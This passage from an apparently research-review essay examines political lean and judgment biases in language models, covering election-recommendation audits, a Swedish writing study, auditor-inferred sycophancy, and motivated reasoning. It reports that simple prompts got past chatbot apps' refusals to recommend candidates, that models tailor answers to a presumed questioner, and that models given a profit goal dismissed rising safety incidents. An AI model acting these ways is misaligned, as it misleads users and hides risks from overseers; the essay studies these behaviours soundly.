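Comparing settings of one model avoids most of these problems. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked claude-opus-5 to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas, 40 times each at five levels of reasoning effort. The dilemmas were about values at work, such as loyalty against fairness, and not about politics. They summarised how firmly the model chose as

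concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing the first option − 0.5|

which is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly. Concentration stayed between 0.925 and 0.961 at every effort level.

This is weak evidence that thinking makes no difference. At the two lowest effort levels the model never thought before answering, and even at the highest it did so in only 157 of 720 answers. Concentration would also stay the same if the model went from choosing one option on a dilemma 95% of the time to choosing the other 95% of the time. The total counts show no net movement, but switches in opposite directions would cancel out. Adas and colleagues compared effort levels on questions closer to politics and also found almost no difference, but they never switched thinking off.

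A political version of this experiment could easily make a model that favors one letter look neutral, as Won and colleagues' results with other models show. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between raising the minimum wage and leaving it alone, and swaps the letters A and B half the time to cancel out any preference for a letter. A model that always answers "B" will then appear to choose each policy half the time. With its reasoning budget restricted, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options on all 18 dilemmas, and its concentration was 0.06. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only four, and its concentration rose to 0.63. If the dilemmas had been political, a careless reader would have concluded that reasoning had given a neutral model strong opinions. Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model sticks to one letter, which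 would prevent this mistake.

### Different companies, different leans

In October 2026, a research group called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in the American midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report, Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

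Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) analyzes the public data, which cover 479 races with three answers per race from each model, or 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and named a Democrat 1,082 times. Those Democratic answers make up 97% of its choices between the two main parties but 75% of all its answers. Grok refused 375 times and named a Republican 952 times, or 66% of all its answers. The two models differ greatly whether or not refusals are counted.

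OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The researchers confirmed that the consumer apps for both models refused. The objection is fair if the figures are used to describe what voters see, but it doesn't explain why the models chose opposite parties when they did choose. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the candidates the apps recommended largely matched the earlier choices.

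Both models could search the web, but they searched differently. GPT looked more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. Even a model that weighed its evidence perfectly could still make a slanted recommendation if its search results were slanted.

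The researchers then switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In an initial run of 30 races, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT seems reasonable, but the one about Grok is less secure. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has a preference, and supplying the names may itself have prompted refusals. Grok's requests also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read.

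Hidden instructions matter because a company can change them quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Grok received new standing instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased, and that users then complained of a tilt to the right. Complaints don't measure a model's lean, but the episode is a reminder that a product's lean can change without any training.

Grok's results were quite different in other tests. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* audit in which six models answered questions on subjects such as the death penalty and the electoral college in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Grok 4.3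 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it took an exclusively left-leaning position more often than an exclusively right-leaning one. The same was true of Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative.

The *Post* took its questions from an earlier study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters from both parties saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. *AI’s Political Architecture*, which one of the study's researchers wrote for Free Systems, adds that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing model. A year later Grok was recommending Republicans, though in response to a very different question.

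Sweden's 2026 election prompted the largest of these audits. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write 148,302 texts in Swedish, such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs, on 107 proposals. Another model labelled each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour (+2) to wholly against (−2). For example, Grok 4.3's texts on introducing a third legal gender averaged −0.46 (11 texts at +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2), while the other five models averaged +0.83.

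Grok was also more favourable than the others to deporting people for minor offences, banning face veils in public and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another, and GPT mostly wrote neutral texts. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. People haven't yet finished checking the labels.

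Another weakness of the distances to parties is that the parties' positions take the values −2, −1, +1 and +2, with no zero. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party stood for. This probably affects GPT most, because its texts on 77 of the 107 proposals were mainly neutral.

### What the differences imply about reasoning training

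The main models from these companies have all had extensive reasoning training, though with different data and methods. In the midterm study, two of them favoured opposite parties in more than 90% of their two-party choices. If reasoning training drew every model towards one political position, the models should be politically similar by now. Other decisions about data, preference tuning, instructions and search can evidently outweigh any effect that reasoning training has on a model's politics.

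The audits can't rule out a shared effect. If training on mathematics moved every model five points to the left, Grok and GPT would still be as far apart as before, so the audits would miss the shift. The training may instead affect models differently, perhaps by making each one better at applying the principles its developer taught it. The audits don't include a version of each model without reasoning training, so they can't separate these possibilities.

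These studies also do not reliably control thinking time. In the Swedish study, Gemini could use only 128 tokens for reasoning. DeepSeek returned 1,720 empty texts, almost all because it reached the length limit, probably after using all its tokens on thinking. Any comparison of the two models would partly reflect those settings.

### Why the tests disagree

Anthropic's own test uses pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposite political sides. A model scores well if it handles both requests equally well. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. The next table shows the results, taken from Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, alongside those of the Swedish study and the *Post*'s audit. The *Post* figures come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean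 left on political questions*.

| Company | *Post* audit: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish study: proposals with mainly neutral texts, out of 107 | Anthropic's test: even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | no figure |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 95% (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) |
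| Musk's xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

OpenAI's model is the most one-sided in the first column and the most neutral in the second. Some of this difference must come from testing different models, and some from the length of the answers. A 30-word answer barely has room for one argument, whereas the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens. OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the *Post*'s findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. The *Post* asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. But with about 30 questions, one answer changes a score by roughly three percentage points, so the difference between Claude and Grok in the first column could be a single answer.

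The tests also measure different kinds of balance. A model can do well on Anthropic's main measure by writing equally forceful essays for and against gun control when users ask for them. The *Post*'s reporter would have marked both essays as one-sided. This may explain how Grok scored 96% for even-handedness but produced very few neutral texts in Sweden, although the Grok models tested were a generation apart.

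Companies can also train models for the quality they measure. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing political views with equal depth, so Claude's 95% score may come more from that training than from anything Claude learned from mathematics. Axios doesn't report whether any of the models had thinking switched on, so the scores can't be used to compare results with and without thinking.

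Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest in Anthropic's test, at 66%, and was the only non-reasoning model tested. This looks like evidence that reasoning helps, but some of the low score depends on how strictly a grader treats evasive answers. *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that a second grader, GPT-5, disagreed with the original Claude grader more about Llama 4 than about any other model. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complicated, whereas Claude did not.

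A prompt's wording can also make a model appear to lean politically. The "neutral" prompts in the Swedish study include requests such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invite an argument in favour. No model produced mainly negative texts on any of the 107 proposals. Two proposals about gender pull in opposite political directions, so comparing their scores helps separate a political lean from a tendency to go along with the prompt. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on adding a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Half the difference is +0.02, so these models apparently went along with whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, and half the difference is −1.19. After this correction, Grok still leans conservative on gender, while the other five models' apparent liberalism on a third gender almost disappears.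 The correction is rough because the two proposals aren't exact opposites.

Models can also lean differently on concrete decisions than on general principles. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss questionnaire for matching voters with candidates, then had some of them vote on 48 real referendums after reading an official summary. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums, most of the eight models in the main comparison agreed most with centrist or centre-right parties. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

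Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so the pattern looks like reluctance to change anything. A test with mostly progressive proposals would have made the same habit look like conservatism. The different formats may explain part of the contrast between the two tests, because the questionnaire allowed four degrees of agreement and the referendums allowed only yes or no.

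A single overall score can hide strong political leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many looked moderate overall only because their positions cancelled out, with some answers more liberal than those of strong Democrats and others more conservative than those of strong Republicans. If reasoning training moved a model left on abortion and right on taxes, its average score might not change. Comparisons before and after training should therefore report each topic separately.

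### Who the model thinks is asking

Most political tests don't specify who is asking the questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three common tests of political opinion, changing only the description of the person asking, and collected 30,990 responses. For 500 survey questions that divide the American parties, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

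| Person asking | Questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats' (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

One sentence about the user turned all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. A sentence introducing the user as a university researcher who studies AI changed almost nothing. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume an unidentified questioner is someone like that. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time if the questioner was not described, 87% if described as progressive and 19% if described as conservative.

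On this account, part of the left lean in standard tests arises because models adjust their answers to suit a presumed liberal academic. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large that part is. A model's guess about what the questioner wants could follow from the answer it would have given anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models furthest to the left at the start moved the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. However, there were only six models, and those that started further left had more room to move right. Some of the movement may also be role-play, because a prompt that begins "As a conservative Republican" resembles the usual way of telling a model to play a part.

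Reasoning models were, if anything, more responsive. On the survey questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, the two that Törnberg and Schimmel call reasoning models, moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the conservative description moved GPT-5 by 1.54 points and GPT-4o by only 0.62. But it moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they don't call a reasoning model, by 1.81. A model that is good at working out what a prompt implies might well adjust its answers more readily to suit the user. But this comparison is between whole products, so the responsiveness could equally come from preference tuning.

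These were mostly questions of opinion, on which adapting to the listener is at worst evasive, but doing the same on factual questions would damage calibration. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that crime fell in 2025 when the user appears to be an academic, and 70% when the user appears to doubt it. Crime did fall, so the Brier penalty is 0.0025 in the first conversation and 0.09 in the second. An evaluation that never describes the user would record only the lower penalty.

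### Tests that check the facts

None of these audits scores whether an answer is true. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports that models' answers about elections aren't always accurate, and a model could give inaccurate answers and still earn an excellent score for balance. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study behind the *Post*'s questions, told Schaul that most political questions have no known true answer. Researchers could still score the factual claims within those questions.

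Balance and accuracy can conflict. In the *Post*'s audit, Gemini offered arguments on both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Doing the same with a settled fact would mislead people. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions on the topics tested conflict with scientific consensus, and Axios mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy appear biased because the facts favour one side. OpenAI's test partly allows for this by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. But the grading model still has to classify questions as open or settled, and if it misclassifies a settled one as open, it will mark down a correct answer.

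Two of the studies come close to scoring models against known correct answers. Chen's prompts include factual questions and false claims for the models to identify, but every prompt is scored on the same mixture of partisanship, tone and relevance. Barmettler compares the models' referendum votes with the actual results, which GPT-5.4 matched 97.9% of the time and Grok 60.4%. However, a majority of voters can be wrong about the facts, and the referendums had already taken place, so a model could have matched the results by remembering them.

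The PolitiFact test that AlDahoul and Zaki used has an answer key, which makes it a better starting point for studying contested facts than any of the opinion tests. But it treated the model's next word as the answer, so a reasoning model couldn't reason before answering.

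## Whether longer thinking reduces biases of judgment

Psychologists often blame common errors of judgment on quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and expect slow deliberation (System 2) to catch them. A reasoning model's written working resembles slow deliberation, so this "dual-process" theory suggests that the more a model thinks before it answers, the less biased its answers should be. If this were true of biases in general, it would be a good reason to expect less partisan error from reasoning models. Most of the evidence concerns thinking time or comparisons between products, not training, and very little of it concerns political facts.

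### A direct test of the prediction

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six well-known biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with an added feature that was supposed to make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models from four companies answered by choosing an option on a scale of 7 or 11. They answered each version ten times at each of several limits on thinking, which took 12,350 calls in all. Kraishan scored the effect of the added feature as

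score = direction × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where the direction is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift the way people usually go. For example, if an irrelevant high number moves a model's average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = +0.16.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score | 95% interval |
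|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Drift towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | Overrate events that come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stay with a failing project they have invested in | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains are described as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
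| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Most of the other biases shifted them in the opposite direction, as if the models were overcorrecting, but only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable.

Kraishan compared the size of reasoning and non-reasoning models' scores, ignoring their sign. The reasoning models' scores were larger by 0.031 on average (p = .157), with an interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The non-reasoning models averaged roughly 0.25, and the interval allows a reduction of at most 0.010, so any benefit from reasoning is likely very small. The comparison used the same model with thinking on and off for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but two different models each for DeepSeek and Qwen.

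Thinking for longer didn't help either, but the test was narrower than planned because three of the four models barely varied how much they thought. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and counted the tokens each model actually used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used about the same number at all three. Only Claude used more tokens as the limit rose (437, 575 and 620), and the size of its bias stayed flat.

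Five scenarios per bias is also very few. Asking seven models the same question ten times gives a precise estimate for that question, but it doesn't show whether a sixth scenario would give the same result. For instance, all seven models leaned against loss aversion, but the interval still includes zero because the size of that lean varied so much across the five scenarios.

The loss-aversion scores have a more serious problem. Kraishan treats a score of zero as unbiased because both versions of a scenario contain the same relevant information, but also suggests that someone who simply maximised expected value would produce the reversal found on these items. If so, an ideal reasoner would score well below zero on them, and a score further below zero could mean better reasoning. Loss aversion contributes roughly a third of the average size of the scores, so this problem could hide a modest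 benefit from thinking. It doesn't affect the anchoring results, where an irrelevant number had as much influence after the longest thinking as after none.

Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

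### Gambles with a calculable answer

Results on risky choices are much more favourable to reasoning models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose one option from each of several pairs. One pair offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so someone who wants the highest average payoff takes it. When the same amounts are losses, that person accepts the certain loss of $3,500.

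The choices of three leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading chat models and 0.14 for the human participants. Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first and whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation, while the chat models often changed their answers.

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were more consistent between gains and losses, but their measure gives a perfect score to anyone who reverses their choice when gains become losses. That includes both the payoff maximiser and someone who shows the classic human bias of taking the certain $3,500 but gambling to avoid a certain loss. The correlation with the payoff maximiser's choices is a better guide.

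Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference, because the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the reasoning models and the chat version did not. Their tests of Olmo 3 checkpoints suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters most. They fitted each checkpoint's choices with a standard model of risky choice, in which one parameter, capped at 1,000, measures how reliably the checkpoint chooses the option it values more. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. Both figures were 1,000 after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. Across all the Olmo versions, Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of these last two stages.

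So the benefit seems to have come mainly from imitating worked reasoning rather than from RLVR. But the test used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the model was already close to the maximum before RLVR began, so the test could hardly have detected further improvement. The chat version's figures were lower at every stage (309 and 130 after SFT), although its developers had started it from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint. Later training on chat examples apparently undid some of what the model had learned.

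These gambles are close to mathematics exercises, because multiplying each payoff by its probability, such as 5,000 by 0.8, is enough to compare the options. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made much the same choices as before, but most of the smaller open reasoning models moved sharply away from payoff maximisation. The mathematical Qwen model's decisiveness for gains fell from 1,000 to 7. Political evidence looks more like the lists, because it comes without stated probabilities, and a minimum-wage study doesn't even include a clean record of past payoffs.

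### Moral verdicts and stereotypes

The form of a question can bias a model's answer. Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas in more than 1.35 million trials in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both every time. Huang attributes most of this bias to a preference for the word "no" and the rest to a preference for whichever option came last.

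When models did a substantial amount of thinking, these artifacts shrank. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero, and the scores of two other Claude models moved by about 0.3. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum thinking nearly removed the preference for a position on the page but left the preference for a word in place. GPT-5.6-Luna instead tended to give an affirmative verdict whatever the words or their order. This tendency fell from 0.42 to 0.22 with more thinking, but the model's score on the simple approve-or-oppose comparison hardly changed, so the usual test would have missed the improvement. Huang found that models asked for a little thinking often did none. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 answered without thinking on 99% of calls.

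A change like this could easily look political. As with Grok's votes in the Swiss referendums, a habit of saying "no" would look like conservatism in a test with mostly progressive proposals. If thinking weakened the habit, the model would seem to become more liberal even if its views stayed the same. Huang also estimated each model's moral position from ratings on several scales, without using yes-or-no answers. Under maximum thinking, Claude Opus 5's position moved by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. Thinking had mostly made its yes-or-no answers reflect its existing position more accurately.

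The results on social stereotypes depend heavily on the model and the test. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to match words with groups, for example by attaching "Ben" or "Julia" to words about careers and families. A model that always gives careers to Ben and families to Julia scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Averaged over 15 stereotypes, turning on thinking cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.589 to 0.181, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 0.519 to 0.491. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130 and its chat model GPT-4.1 scored 0.413, though these are different products rather than one model with thinking turned on and off.

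Apsel and Jones also tested whether deliberation weakens harmless associations, using neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". It didn't weaken them in any model, which suggests that deliberation doesn't weaken automatic associations in general. They suggest that thinking gives more weight to values that developers taught the model, and developers teach models to avoid racial stereotypes but not these harmless associations. This explanation fits their results, though they didn't examine the models' reasoning.

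If the same thing happens with politics, the effect of thinking will depend on what the developer taught the model. A model trained to follow the evidence might become more accurate when it thinks, while one trained to present both sides might use the extra time to find an opposing view of a settled fact. Neither result would be much evidence about the effect of training on mathematics.

*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Nian, 2025) used another test, the BBQ benchmark, in which some questions give too little information to identify the person responsible, so the right answer is that it isn't known. Reasoning models were more accurate overall but often relied more on stereotypes, especially on these ambiguous questions. Their wrong answers were also more likely to follow reasoning that mentioned a stereotype.

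*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It tracked the gap between a model's predictions for paired versions of the same case as the model reasoned. When biased reasoning appeared partway through, the gap then grew until the model confidently gave different answers. Otherwise, the gap stayed near zero or shrank. On this account, thinking mainly makes a model more confident in whatever its reasoning has accumulated. That would harm calibration on political claims, because the model would gain unwarranted confidence in the answers that had gone wrong.

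### Deference to authorities and majorities

People often support false claims about crime by citing an expert or saying that everyone agrees. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with ten options and added a statement citing an authority in support of a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the addition. R1-70B is Llama 3.3 after supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

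| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | R1-70B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 → 33 | 94 → 91 | 41 → 29 | 57 → 38 |
| Chemistry | 51 → 20 | 91 → 78 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 38 |
| History | 67 → 49 | 69 → 52 | 69 → 52 | 61 → 29 |
| Psychology | 78 → 66 | 82 → 70 | 76 → 70 | 71 → 45 |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the false authority much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry. In history and psychology it lost almost exactly as many points as V3, and R1-70B lost far more than the chat model built on the same base. A likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to remember a historical fact. Most contested political claims are like the history questions in this respect. However, these comparisons are between products, so they can't show what RLVR did.

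When models judged which of two answers was better, a false statement that most people favoured the worse one cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% and V3's from 70% to 25% on one set of human preferences. On factual questions, accuracy fell much less. The published figures for history and psychology are identical for both reasoning models, which suggests a copying error, so the mathematics and chemistry results are safer to rely on.

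Wang and colleagues also found that the reasoning models were more likely to prefer the second of two answers when a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" came between them. This weakness looks like a by-product of their training. The models may have learned to expect a better answer after such phrases, and so favor the second answer even when the phrase gives no reason to.

### Defending a first answer

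Of the biases in these studies, favouring existing beliefs is the closest to partisan error, because a model's starting beliefs on political questions may already lean to one side. Anchoring and the effect of the word "no" can also distort a political answer, but they don't depend on which side the answer favours.

Researchers disagree about how common confirmation bias is in models. Kraishan tested seven models, and all of them leaned against the bias, though on only five scenarios. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions that new information can overturn, as when someone who has concluded that a bird can fly learns that it is a penguin. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly stated that the new information weakened the conclusion but then affirmed it anyway. Extended thinking suppressed the bias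 in Qwen3-32B, which is encouraging, but only one model showed this result.

But longer thinking can improve results without reducing bias. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 11 models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing tests. The models that more often proposed tests incompatible with their current guess succeeded more often. Switching on thinking greatly improved the success rate without making the models propose more such tests. They must have improved in some other way, perhaps by thinking of better rules to guess.

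On questions that depend on remembered facts, longer thinking can reinforce an error. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from the reasoning of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, the model went through a few possibilities and declined to answer. At higher effort, its reasoning began with uncertainty, added recalled or invented details that supported an early guess, and ended with a confident wrong answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a related pattern in Mistral-7B, an older model without reasoning training. How strongly the model favored an answer before reasoning was correlated with the kind of rationale it then wrote.

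*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure this that needs no answer key. It treats a model's confidence at the start of its working as a prior belief and its confidence at the end as a posterior. For a Bayesian reasoner,

expected final belief = starting belief

because any change that the reasoner could predict should already be part of the starting belief. Take Ana from the earlier example, who gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and is about to read a report from a source she knows to be sound. She expects a positive report with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%, and it would raise her belief to 92%. A negative report has a probability of 35% and would lower it to 57%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 80%.

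Suppose that claims a model first puts at 80% end at 90% on average after it thinks, and that claims it first puts at 20% end at 10%. Its beliefs predictably move further in the direction they already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Because the method doesn't need an answer key, it is attractive for political claims, including those on which experts disagree. But it can't replace a test of accuracy. If the model was underconfident at first, moving its estimates closer to 0% or 100% would improve its calibration. And a model that started with badly slanted beliefs and never changed them would show no entrenchment.

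### Motivated reasoning in models

Some theories predict that thinking will make partisan error worse. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that a social identity can direct a chain of thought from its first step, so that every later step helps justify the conclusion that suits the identity. Its main illustration is the gun-ban experiment, whose central finding has mostly failed to replicate in people. The mechanism could still occur in a model if something gives the model an identity or a goal.

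Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of political opinion with AI models in place of people, and the models didn't seem to respond as people had. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total and asked for opinions on matters such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. Some versions encouraged loyalty to a party, for instance by warning people that they would have to justify their party affiliation, while others encouraged accuracy. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five companies, and checked whether the versions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in the models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the versions come out in the same order for people and models, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

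No model matched people closely, and reasoning made no clear difference. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 0.17 over the four studies, and its chat model GPT-4o mini averaged 0.24. Reasoning had one small advantage in the two studies that also collected ratings of the arguments. There, o3-mini's opinions correlated more strongly with its own ratings (0.67 and 0.66) than GPT-4o mini's did (0.53 and 0.39), though less strongly than people's did.

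Four of the five reasoning models left too many questions unanswered in at least two studies. Pate and colleagues describe this as opting out, and for some models the rate of missing answers did vary with the topic or the wording. But they allowed the reasoning models only 2,000 tokens, after finding that a limit of 1,000 produced many missing answers, so some of these models may have run out of tokens before answering.

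This study is not evidence that models are unbiased. A model that supported the Democratic position in every version of every study would be thoroughly partisan, but it would show no human-like motivated reasoning because appeals to party loyalty would not change its answers. The studies also measured support for policies, which has no correct answer.

Giving a model a partisan identity changes its behaviour. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models played social media users who were neutral, left-wing or right-wing. The neutral users generally didn't endorse messages that relied on persuasion techniques, while the partisan users were more polarised in what they endorsed, particularly when messages used these techniques. Pate and colleagues cite Dash and others, who concluded that models with assigned personas reason in a motivated, human-like way.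 But when Pate and colleagues added demographic personas to the study of fracking and nanotubes, the models still didn't match the human results.

These findings may be less contradictory than they look. A model that plays a conservative and endorses conservative messages is following its prompt, whereas Pate and colleagues were looking for a subtler response to appeals for loyalty or accuracy. Persona studies help predict how a model will behave when a campaign or a user assigns it a side, but they are much less useful for predicting how it will behave without one.

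A goal can have a similar effect to an identity. So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, had eight reasoning models review safety documents for a fictional manufacturer. One document reported that workplace incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator noted that they were still below the threshold for reporting to the board. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, while warning it against both needless alarms and missed risks. This addition raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to inform the board from 74.4% to 60.5%.

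The models noticed the danger with or without the profit goal, mentioning it in more than 99% of their working. But with the goal, the share that used financial reasons to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the models rated the same incidents as less severe. According to So, this is motivated reasoning and not merely instruction-following, because telling the models to prioritise safety had no comparable effect. That argument isn't conclusive, because a safety goal may have added nothing new to the prompt, which already contained company policies telling the models to escalate possible systemic risks.

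In a preliminary follow-up, So varied the reasoning effort of five of the models. The profit goal raised risk-dismissing answers from OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 points at low and default effort, and by only 3 at high effort. This is the best evidence that more thinking can counter a motive, but it is weak. There were about 420 trials, or around 14 answers on average for each combination of model, effort and prompt, so a difference of two or three answers could account for the change. The follow-up gives no corresponding figures for Grok 3 Mini, the other susceptible model. The remaining three models, which had resisted the profit goal in the main experiment, also resisted it at every level of effort, which suggests that other parts of their training mattered more than how long they thought.

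So's design would adapt well to politics. A researcher could give a model real crime figures, tell it that it works for a Republican campaign, a Democratic campaign or nobody, then ask it before and after thinking how likely a claim about crime is to be true. None of these studies did this, varied thinking time on a balanced set of political claims with known answers, or repeated such a test before and after RLVR on mathematics. The condition with no campaign would be the most important, because most users don't assign the model a side and any lean in those answers would have to come from the model.

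## Rewards aimed at forecasts, opinions and political balance

When a model trains on mathematics, its political answers never affect the reward. Researchers have also tried rewarding political answers directly, based on forecasts of real events, the opinions of particular people and parties, or equal treatment of left and right. The effects are often large, but each reward improves only what it measures, which may not be accuracy.

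### How events supply an answer key

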